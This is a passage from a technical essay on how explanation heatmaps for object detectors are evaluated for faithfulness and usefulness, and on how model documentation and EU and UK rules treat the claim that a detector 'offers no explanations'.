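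The insertion scores are the table's best evidence that D-RISE is more faithful, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards D-RISE. The deletion and insertion tests measure the same similarity score that D-RISE uses to weight its masks, whereas the gradient maps explain only the class probability.

Chen and colleagues' results on Grounding DINO show the same pattern. Deletion scores for D-RISE, D-HSIC and ODAM were 0.040, 0.044 and 0.052, while their pointing-game scores were 0.95, 0.73 and 0.54. Grad-CAM's deletion score was much worse, at 0.15. Deletion scores can evidently reveal a very poor map, but they differ only slightly among the better methods.

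### Scrambling the detector's weights

Some heatmaps look convincing because they trace the edges in a photograph, which a simple filter could do without a trained network. One way to catch this is to randomise the detector's weights, which erases everything it learned. If the new heatmap still looks like the original, the original can't depend much on what the detector learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for classifiers in 2018.

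Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on a detector with randomized weights and got unintelligible maps, which is what a faithful method should produce. A masking method should pass this test easily, because the randomized detector no longer finds the target object under any mask.

Gradient methods are at greater risk. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four of them on three detectors, using 15 COCO images. Two were guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, and integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the photograph fades in from a blank image. The other two were versions of these methods averaged over noisy copies of the image. The researchers randomised the weights in stages, starting with the last layers, and scored the final maps by eye out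 of 7, using six criteria such as whether the texture changed and whether the map still traced edges.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation (both versions) | Integrated gradients (both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Faster R-CNN's maps kept a checkerboard pattern even when all the weights were random. SSD's maps still traced edges sharply, and the paper concludes that they are insensitive to the weights. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with SSD's score of 5, or with another passage in which all the methods pass. Part of the problem is that a method passes if it meets any one of the six criteria, one of which requires only that the range of values change.

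Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. The scores fit this, but some of EfficientDet's advantage has a technical cause. Guided backpropagation modifies gradients at units called ReLUs, and EfficientDet has none, so there it acts like plain gradients. The two guided methods therefore did not work the same way on all three detectors.

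A second check randomises the training data. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained one SSD detector normally on images of marine debris and another with random labels and distorted boxes. None of the methods failed, because each produced different maps for the two detectors. For some classes, however, the maps differed only in intensity and texture, so the researchers suggested checking each class separately.

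Passing these checks is a minimum requirement, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still be wrong about the trained detector. Failing them may not be conclusive either. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a later study of classifiers in which plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test that used images combining several objects or showing only parts of them.

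### Images unlike any in training

Halfway through a deletion test, half of the image is black. A detector trained on ordinary photographs was not trained on images like this, so its score may drop either because the missing pixels contained the evidence or because the damage itself disrupted the network. Insertion has the same problem in reverse, since it begins with a few patches of pixels on a blank background.

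Damaging an image can also create false detections. This seems to have happened in the results that Andres and colleagues report for a robot's gripper. Each image contained at most one gripper, so deletion and D-Deletion should have given similar scores, but for D-RISE's maps they were 0.28 and 0.006. On average, the gripper's label changed or disappeared after 0.6% of the pixels were removed. If it had never returned, the deletion score would have been at most about 0.006. Most of the 0.28 therefore probably came from false detections of grippers in badly damaged images, after the detector had lost the real one.

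These phantom detections can affect which settings look best. When Andres and colleagues coarsened D-RISE's mask grid from 16 by 16 cells to 4 by 4, the average deletion score for people and grippers improved from 0.20 to 0.05, but D-Deletion worsened slightly, from 0.044 to 0.050.

The fill colour affects deletion tests as it does masking methods. If a detector mistakes black patches on ice for seals, erasing a seal in black could leave a silhouette that it still detects as a seal, and a correct heatmap would get a bad deletion score. A method that uses black masks may also have an advantage in a test that erases in black, since both measure the detector's response to the same artificial change.

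No method fully solves the problem that images with removed pixels are unfamiliar to the detector. Filling the gaps with realistic background requires another model, which may restore the evidence that was removed. Retraining the detector on the damaged images makes them familiar, but the test then evaluates a different detector. A more modest precaution is to repeat the test with several fills. If D-RISE beats ODAM with black, grey and blurred pixels, the result is unlikely to be due to the choice of fill.

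### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites research by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four benchmarks. The median correlation between rankings from methods commonly treated as interchangeable was below 0.5. The study did not cover detectors, whose explanations can also differ because a map can explain the label, the box or both.

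Two explanation maps can disagree and both be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods measure the same quantity against the same baseline and with the same kind of changes to the input. D-RISE and ODAM usually don't meet this condition, because D-RISE measures the effect of blacking out large patches, while ODAM uses the response to tiny changes in a feature map. Before choosing between them, an engineer should check that both explain the same output and divide the image equally finely.

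The tests can also rank methods differently, so the choice of test can determine which method looks better in a paper that reports only one. Kuroki and Yamasaki compared Grad-CAM with E2X, an older method that averages importance over superpixels, on the detector YOLOv5s. E2X was better on deletion (0.09 versus 0.14, where lower is better), and Grad-CAM was better on insertion (0.50 versus 0.33).

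Some of this disagreement is about what "faithful" means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) contrasts two senses. In the first, an explanation is faithful if it is part of the model's internal computation. In the second, it is faithful if removing what it identifies lowers the model's score. An attention map from DETR is plausibly faithful in the first sense, but it can omit context whose removal would harm the detection. There is no basis for calling a D-RISE explanation faithful in the first sense, because D-RISE does not use the network's internals.

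How well an explanation matches the object's outline is a third quantity, and it can improve without faithfulness improving. The title of *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives this warning about models trained to produce tidier explanations. Zhao and Chan's special training, for example, put more of ODAM's heat inside the boxes but lowered its insertion score.

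### What the impossibility theorems rule out

One response to the many imperfect tests is to choose a method whose rules guarantee good behaviour. Kuroki and Yamasaki designed their Shapley-value method, BSED, for this reason. Two of the rules are completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's value depends only on that feature's effect.

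Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these two rules together can make a method useless for some common questions. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model's output would change if a patch became slightly brighter or darker, and uses the patch's value in the explanation to decide. Sensitivity is how reliably the engineer recognises models that respond to the patch, and specificity is how reliably the engineer clears models that don't. For any complete and linear method, and any class of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the guaranteed levels satisfy:

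specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the engineer is guaranteed to use the explanation to identify at least 90% of the models that respond, they can be guaranteed to correctly clear at most 10% of those that don't. They would do as well by ignoring the explanation and answering "it responds" at random 90% of the time.

Suppose two models each have one feature, the brightness of a patch, which is 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the black baseline. Model A's score rises from 0.3 at the baseline to 0.8 at half brightness and then stays level. Model B's score stays at 0.3 until the brightness reaches 0.7, then climbs steeply to 0.8 at the photograph's brightness. Completeness gives the patch a value of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in both models. But a slight change from the photograph's brightness has no effect on model A's score and a large effect on model B's. The value depends on the score at the distant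 baseline, so it doesn't show how the model responds to small changes in the photograph.

The result is a worst-case guarantee, so a method could still do well on typical models. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for one family of simple curves, a complete and linear explanation has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

The theorems are most relevant to detector methods based on Shapley values, such as BSED and FSOD, and to integrated gradients, which Padmanabhan and colleagues tested. BSED follows the rules only approximately. On COCO, the sum of its values differed from the required total by 0.18 on average, on a scale where a perfect detection scores 1. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to BSED, but that doesn't make BSED any more reliable.

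The theorems don't cover plain gradients, LIME-based methods such as SODEx, or random-masking methods such as D-RISE. They also don't cover Grad-CAM, ODAM or Visual Precision Search, whose values don't have to add up to a fixed total. Layer-wise relevance propagation preserves a total, but the theorems don't cover it either because they also require linearity and a baseline.

A method the theorems don't cover may still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has proved when masking methods like RISE work. They prove that plain gradients give correct answers about sufficiently tiny changes. But when they tested gradients, LIME and three other methods on image classifiers, all five performed close to random guessing. They tested the methods on single pixels in small images, which is a harsh test for methods meant to find important regions.

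The theorems also concern changes that stop short of the baseline, so if the baseline is black, they don't rule out using Shapley values to find out what happens when a patch turns completely black. Even then, the values can mislead, because they are the same for both bicycle detectors.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then putting it to the model directly, by running it many times. For a single feature, they test n random changes and conclude that the model responds if any of them moves the output by more than ε. This never accuses a model that doesn't respond, and it catches one that does with a probability of at least:

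1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the largest change allowed, and L limits how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs, which would take YOLOv3 almost five minutes at the speed Petsiuk and colleagues measured. Nobody knows L for a typical detector, so the guarantee is hard to use as it stands. But many practical questions are narrower. An engineer needs only one edited photograph and one run to find out whether a detector still reports a particular sink when a plain wall replaces the tap.

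## Whether explanations help the people who use them

An inspector may misread a faithful heatmap, and an unfaithful one may happen to highlight the broken part of a circuit board, so finding out whether explanations help requires studies with people. These studies measure whether people prefer one explanation to another, trust the model more because of it, use it to predict when the model will be wrong, or make better decisions with it. Researchers often merge these four outcomes, but one can improve while another gets worse. For example, someone who finds a heatmap of a fire hydrant convincing may trust the detector more, and then fail to notice when it reports a hydrant because of a blue dot.

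### Which explanation people prefer

To test D-RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues asked people to compare its heatmaps for two detectors, YOLOv3 (55.3% mAP on COCO) and the weaker YOLOv3-Tiny (33.1%). They chose 242 objects that both detectors had identified correctly. Participants saw each object with one heatmap for each detector, labelled "Robot 1" and "Robot 2" at random, and rated which explanation was more reasonable on a scale from 2 to −2. The 32 participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, gave 1,210 ratings, five per object.

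The 32 users favoured the stronger detector's map in 50.2% of answers, the weaker one's in 27.4%, and presumably neither in the remaining 22.4%. The paper describes these figures as shares of users, but no whole number of users out of 32 gives 50.2%.

Participants could judge the detectors only by their heatmaps, so the maps evidently carried some information about which detector was better. But judging which map looks more reasonable means judging plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues present the study as an evaluation of trust, yet nobody rated a detector without a heatmap, so the study can't show whether heatmaps change trust. It also can't show whether heatmaps help people notice wrong detections, because both detectors were right about every object.

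People also seem to prefer having an explanation to having none. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of image classifiers (not detectors) with 950 participants. They asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses, such as driving.

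### Comparing heatmaps with human gaze

Some researchers measure plausibility by comparing heatmaps with where people look, instead of asking for opinions. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN on driving photographs. They tracked the eyes of 49 people searching one set of 160 photographs for cars, trucks and buses, and of 27 people searching another set. They blurred and combined the points where people's eyes rested to make one gaze map per photograph. *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (2021) also uses gaze as the reference for Grad-CAM maps, but for a network that anticipates crashes.

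Comparing an explanation with a map of human gaze can only measure plausibility, because the gaze map contains no information about the detector. The gaze map would be the same for a normal detector, one that relied on blue dots, and one with random weights. For the detector that relied on the dots, a faithful explanation would highlight them and score badly, as in the pointing game.

Measurements by Liu and colleagues support treating a heatmap's similarity to gaze as separate from the quality that insertion and deletion scores measure. For individual images, similarity to gaze had a correlation with the insertion score of 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. Its correlations with the deletion score were close to zero.

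When Liu and colleagues used the gaze maps themselves as explanations, the maps mostly had better insertion scores than the gradient-based heatmaps. They infer that people and detectors use similar features, and that the gradient methods capture these features poorly. That may be right, but the gaze maps could also score better because they cover vehicles with smooth, connected patches. Restoring a connected patch is a good way to bring back a detection, whatever the detector relied on in the full photograph.

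They also built a method that makes its heatmaps more like human gaze by adjusting eight numbers, which control how it weights and smooths the gradients and features. For detectors, this improved plausibility and most of the faithfulness scores. For classifiers, it generally improved plausibility but reduced faithfulness. With only eight numbers to adjust, the method can make only limited changes to a map. A more flexible method could learn to produce human-looking maps regardless of what the detector used.

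### Trust

In one of the *HIVE* tasks, participants saw a bird classifier's prediction with an explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so participants had to rely on the explanation. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, people accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With ProtoPNet, a prototype network of the kind Rudin recommends, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones.

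Kim and colleagues conclude in *HIVE* that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. Participants believed many wrong predictions that came with explanations, but no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the belief. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid the similarity values that prototype networks use, so its results may be unfair to prototypes.

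In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) studied trust in actual detectors. Their participants all had some experience with machine learning and wore a headset that overlaid a YOLO detector's heatmaps on the objects around them. In a demonstration with a fridge, the heatmap for a can of beans also highlighted a similar-looking can of pet food.

The first six participants had mixed reactions. One said, "I would trust it more because now I understand why and when it fails." Another trusted the detector less after seeing that objects in the background confused it. Both reactions are reasonable. This is a problem for studies that count more trust as a success, because a good explanation should lower people's trust in an unreliable detector.

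A second study, with 16 people, found no significant difference in trust between viewing heatmaps in the headset and viewing them on recorded images. Because both versions had heatmaps, the study doesn't show whether the heatmaps themselves affected trust.

### Predicting errors

To predict a model's errors, a person needs an accurate idea of how it behaves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 participants studied five examples of an image classifier's decisions, then predicted its answers for seven new images. One group's examples came with maps from a separate algorithm that highlighted eye-catching parts of each image without using the classifier. This group predicted less accurately than people who saw no maps. An unfaithful map can therefore be worse than none, because it misleads people about how the model behaves.

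In the main *HIVE* task, participants saw four possible classes for a photograph, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it was wrong. The heatmaps were therefore least useful when the classifier was wrong, which is when people most needed help. Standard measures of how well a heatmap matches the object's location, such as the pointing game, were almost unrelated to how well people did on these tasks.

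In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues, again using classifiers, compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten common conditions. All seven did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. These results matter because radiologists might hope to catch errors by checking whether the heatmap falls on the abnormality.

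When a heatmap misses the abnormality, it may be misrepresenting what the network relied on, or the network may have relied on something other than the abnormality. The benchmark can't distinguish between these two cases, and neither can a radiologist looking at one patient's X-ray.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested directly whether heatmaps contain a warning of errors. They trained two classifiers on X-rays from one US hospital and evaluated them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each heatmap, they computed:

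enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest occupies

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the whole image would give 1.

Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to catch. But for one classifier, a convolutional network, the typical enrichment was about 1.6 whether the flag was right or wrong. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag from this network would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.50.

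| Test site | Enrichment | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Enrichment was informative only in Hanoi, and even there it was less useful than confidence. Keeping the more confident half of the network's flags in Hanoi reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50%. An error detector tuned at the training hospital did worse in Hanoi when it combined confidence with enrichment than when it used confidence alone. Flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital, but less likely to be wrong in Hanoi.

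These results cover only one property of a heatmap. A map can be entirely inside the chest but on the wrong lung, and the enrichment score would not reflect this error, though a radiologist might notice it. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps.

### Making better decisions

The most encouraging evidence comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI model's score for each whole image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. The models did not draw boxes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on images with a defect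 or lesion.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps improved accuracy in both experiments without slowing anyone down. The factory workers improved on every measure. The radiologists didn't find more lesions, but they raised fewer false alarms. They also agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Since the AI was usually right, agreeing with it more often could have raised their accuracy even if the heatmaps didn't help them judge individual outputs.

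The figures for overruling wrong outputs are uncertain. The models' published accuracy implies that each model was wrong on only five images, and a different five might have given a different result.

The benefit could also be smaller for object detectors, because they already give users a box. Participants without a heatmap had no indication of where the suspected defect or lesion was. The factory heatmaps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, which is close to what a defect detector's box does. Researchers would have to compare boxes alone with boxes plus heatmaps to find out what the heatmaps add.

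Written explanations can also lead people to follow a model's mistakes. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which people diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with AI help. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered the accuracy of people without medical training by 14.6%, and adding a language model's explanation increased the drop to 21.1%. Doctors were harder to mislead, and explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer. But with explanations, their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

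Few researchers measure how explanations affect users' decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found none that had tested how explanations affect the people reading the scans.

### False reassurance and the reply to it

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods can't support decisions about individual patients. If a model reports pneumonia and its heatmap is bright over the lower right lung, a doctor may take this as a sign that the model used the right part of the image and that the diagnosis is sound. But the heatmap could look just as convincing if the patient had no pneumonia. The paper recommends thorough validation instead, and warns against requiring explainability for clinical use.

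The results of Chapagai and colleagues support this argument, since heatmaps for wrong flags were usually as plausible as those for correct ones. The Siemens experiment is the best evidence that the argument doesn't apply everywhere. The workers had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting, so they could check the highlighted spot for a missing component themselves. In that situation, the heatmap only has to point to the right place, and its faithfulness to the model doesn't matter much. A faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to check by eye, so a radiologist has more reason to rely on the model's judgement.

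A common reply is that explanations are still useful to developers and auditors, who don't have to make a decision from a single map. They can average heatmaps over thousands of detections, as Petsiuk and colleagues did when they discovered the role of the tap, and then test their suspicions on edited photographs. A misleading map wastes some of their time but doesn't harm a patient. Some participants in the headset study used heatmaps this way, to find objects that might trigger false detections. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps for the same condition often changed between hospitals. An auditor could use such a change as a sign that the new images differ from the old ones, though it wouldn't show whether the model had become less accurate.

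This reply is compatible with what Ghassemi and colleagues say about individual patients, but the evidence for it is mostly demonstrations by researchers who already knew their methods well. Petsiuk and colleagues say that the true benefits will come only when developers use such insights to improve their models significantly, which they leave to future work. Ordinary users may also need to know what to look for. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, the only participants who rejected the compromised classifier already knew about possible shortcuts.

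## What a report says when it says a model offers no explanations

The sentence "This model offers no explanations" in an object detector's documentation could mean that the detector returns no reasons with its boxes, that nobody has run an explanation method on it, or that no method could produce an explanation. These claims need different evidence, and the first two can be true even if the third is false.

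### Three readings of the sentence

A user can easily check the claim about outputs by running the detector on a photograph. The claim is usually true, but it adds little to what the term "object detector" already implies.

The claim that nobody has run an explanation method on a model describes what people have done, not the model itself. Developers know what their own team has done but not what everyone else has, and the claim can go out of date. Petsiuk and colleagues published heatmaps for Faster R-CNN in 2020, five years after Ren and colleagues introduced it. A developer can safely write "we have not run an explanation method", with a date and a version number.

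The claim that no explanation can be obtained is too strong for any detector that people can query. Several explanation methods need only inputs and outputs, and even without these methods, someone can edit a photograph and see whether the detections change. The claim may be true for a particular person, such as a driver who was fined and can't send edited photographs to the roadside camera's detector. In that case the obstacle is access, which the operator could provide.

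Some people who make the strong claim may mean something stricter by "explanation", such as a complete account of how the network turned pixels into a box. No current method provides that for a deep detector, so this version of the claim is defensible. But it is true of deep networks in general, so it doesn't distinguish this detector from others. It also doesn't rule out partial answers, such as whether a detection depends on the tap.

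### What the sentence gets right and what it omits

The sentence is still a useful warning. It discourages readers from treating a box or a confidence score as a reason, and it gives them no untested heatmap to rely on. A hospital that needs reasons for each detection will know it must look elsewhere or run its own tests.

The sentence omits information, most of which a developer could give without any heatmaps. Readers may want to know whether the detector relies on context, as the sink detector relied on taps, and whether the developer already knows of any shortcuts. They may also want to know what access auditors can get, because this determines which explanation methods they can use.

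The sentence also leaves out why there are no explanations. A developer who tried three methods and got contradictory heatmaps knows more than one who never tried, but both could write "no explanations".

### Model cards and registers in practice

A document can have a section on explainability without explaining how the model works. NVIDIA's *PeopleNet*, a model card for a detector that finds people in shops, industrial sites and "smart spaces", has a page titled "Explainability". On the line for how the model works, NVIDIA wrote "People detected when shown in camera field of view". This describes the detector's task, and it would be equally true whether the detector recognised people by their faces or by their hard hats.

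The rest of the page is more useful because it warns against using the detector in low light, with very small or very large objects, or where lives depend on it. NVIDIA's *PeopleNet AMR*, the card for a related detector for mobile robots, gives limits that a robot maker could test. Accuracy may fall for people who occupy less than 20 by 20 pixels or are less than 40% visible. But the card describes how the model works only by listing its outputs.

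These pages follow a format that NVIDIA describes in *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*. In that format, the explainability page covers a model's example uses, intended users, "decision logic" and compliance review. The two cards cover all of these except the decision logic. Low demand may be part of the reason, since the people NVIDIA surveyed most wanted information about performance and licensing.

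*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the original template for model cards. None of its nine sections covers interpretability, and the paper mentions saliency maps only as a possible extra. If a card follows this template and has no saliency maps, readers can't infer whether anyone made any. The template does include results broken down by groups of people, environments and instruments, which can expose some shortcuts without a saliency map.

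An entry in Amsterdam's public register of algorithms gives detailed information about a detector without explaining individual detections. *Blurring as a Service* describes a YOLOv5 detector that finds people and number plates in street panoramas so that software can blur them. It catches about 95% of people and 97% of number plates close to the camera. Staff check a sample from each batch by hand, correct reported errors and review the system every year. The city also investigated whether the detector recognises some groups of people less well than others, and the entry links to that analysis, an audit report and the code.

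The lack of explanations for individual detections seems acceptable here. Anyone looking at a panorama can see whether a face is blurred, and the city has tuned the detector to blur too much, which means many errors only blur a scooter or tree.

The entry also includes a partial explanation of the misses. Staff looked at a sample and found that the people the detector missed were usually hard to recognise anyway, for example because they were partly behind a tree. This pattern doesn't prove that the tree caused the miss, which could be tested by pasting a tree in front of people the detector normally finds. Because the entry names YOLOv5, an outside researcher can tell that D-RISE would suit the detector and that EIVE, which needs object queries, would not. The entry doesn't mention whether outsiders can get the trained weights.

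### How often developers report explanations

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 20% of the cards covered interpretability, compared with more than 90% for architecture and for evaluation metrics. The sample mixed many kinds of model, so the 20% figure isn't specific to detectors. The paper also proposes a scorecard for documentation that gives no points for interpretability, so a developer could get full marks without mentioning it.

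Such counts depend on what the researchers accept as interpretability. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, so a count based on headings could easily miss a useful explanation. It would also wrongly include PeopleNet's "Explainability" page.

Model cards often lack other information besides explanations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. The analysis did not count interpretability.

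Reviews of medical research give similarly low figures. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (Fanelli, Tisci and colleagues, 2026) covers studies of bone loss around dental implants, most of which used detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The other two reviews are less relevant to detectors. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) combines detection with classification, tumour outlining and other tasks. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* (Salama, Godinich and colleagues, 2026) covers models that predict heart damage after radiotherapy, which are not detectors. The last column of the table gives the share of studies that tested a model on data from an independent source.

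| Review | Studies | Used or reported an explanation method | Tested on independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanelli and colleagues | 10 | 10% | 0% |
| Brak and colleagues | 213 | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Salama and colleagues (prediction models only) | 31 | 13% | 19% |

These percentages describe what the papers reported. A team that made heatmaps but left them out of its paper is counted the same as a team that never made any. The figures therefore don't show how often teams ran an explanation method, or whether one could be run.

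The last column matters because some philosophers argue that thorough validation can make explanations unnecessary. That argument doesn't justify the missing explanations in most of these studies, because they also lacked a test on independent data.

One of the dental studies shows that "no explanations" can apply to only part of a system. It used YOLOv3 to locate the implant and its crown, then measured the bone loss with geometric procedures. A dentist could follow the measurement but couldn't tell why YOLOv3 put the box where it did.

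### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its main documentation duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. The instructions for use must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

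The Act doesn't define those two words. On a narrow reading, a developer whose detector has no explanation feature has nothing to describe, so "no explanations" would be a complete answer. On a broader reading, the developer should at least mention that users can query the detector with masked images. The broader reading fits the purpose of Article 13 better, since users have to interpret the output whether or not the detector has an explanation feature. Neither reading requires a heatmap for every detection. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on this part of the Act, which could settle which reading is correct.

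Annex IV lists the technical documentation that developers must prepare for regulators. This documentation includes the system's general logic, the main design choices and any technical measures that help users interpret the output. If PeopleNet were part of a high-risk system, its one line about people in the camera's field of view would hardly count as a description of the general logic. But the public may never see this documentation.

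Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" when it uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that affects them. The explanations cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

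This right covers the decision but may not cover the detection that led to it. Suppose the roadside camera that mistook a wallet for a phone counts as high-risk. The police might satisfy Article 86 by telling the driver that a detector selected the photograph, an officer checked it, and the fine is based on what the officer saw. The driver would still not know whether dark gloves had triggered the detector.

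Whether these duties apply depends on how an organisation uses the detector. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the two routes to high-risk status. Annex III lists sensitive areas, such as biometrics, law enforcement and migration, while Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 applies only to Annex III systems, so a patient whose X-ray was read by a detector regulated solely as a medical device has no right to an explanation under it.

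*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 13 and Annex IV, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, and the exceptions reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* do not include Article 86, so the right appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Someone who asks for an explanation before then might struggle to enforce the right.

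The 2026 regulation also means that Article 13 will not apply directly to detectors that protect people from machines. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A detector has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The same network could therefore fall under these rules when a company sells it to stop a robot arm, but not when a shop uses it to count customers.

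### The UK transparency standard

The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) is a format in which public bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. It is mandatory for central government departments and recommended for other public bodies. Records are meant to cover the type of model, its performance, bias checks, human review, appeals and risks. The format has no separate field for explanations, and "convolutional neural network" is enough to describe a model's architecture. UKAuthority's *GDS updates Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard* describes a later version with refined prompts for each field.

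A detector often supplies an unexplained input to a decision that comes with reasons, as a travel-time model does in a fictional example from the guidance. In the example, a council assigns school places using two models. The first applies the admissions rules and gives a short written reason for each place. It relies on travel times estimated by the second, a deep neural network, and the example mentions no reasons for those estimates. A parent might learn that a child lives too far from a school without finding out why the network estimated a journey of 50 minutes.

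The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly, so a blurring service like Amsterdam's might not need a record in the UK.

### Rewriting "no explanations"

A developer who has never run an explanation method can still replace "the model offers no explanations" with a clearer statement, such as "The detector returns boxes and scores without reasons. As of June 2026, we have not run an explanation method on version 2.1. Auditors can query the detector on request." Readers then know which of the three claims the developer is making.

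A developer who has run a method can report much more. The entry below is for a detector that warns forklift drivers when someone is behind them. The detector and all its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Boxes and confidence scores for one class, "person". The detector gives no reasons while running. |
| Method | In June 2026, we ran D-RISE on version 2.1 with 300 randomly chosen test images, each 640 pixels square. We made heatmaps for the 640 people it found and the 60 it missed. |
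| Settings | 5,000 masks per image, on a 16 by 16 grid with soft edges and half the cells visible on average. We ran the full set with black fill and again with grey. Each mask's weight was the highest IoU × confidence among the unfiltered candidates. |
| Checks | The average insertion score was 0.58, compared with 0.34 when we restored pixels in random order. Black and grey fill gave the same brightest region for 91% of the people. New masks gave the same brightest region for 28 of 30 people. |
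| Findings | The average heatmap is brightest on the head and on high-visibility vests. The detector found 96% of people with vests and 80% of people without. When we recoloured the vests of 200 detected people grey, it missed 46 of them. When we recoloured their trousers instead, it missed 6. |
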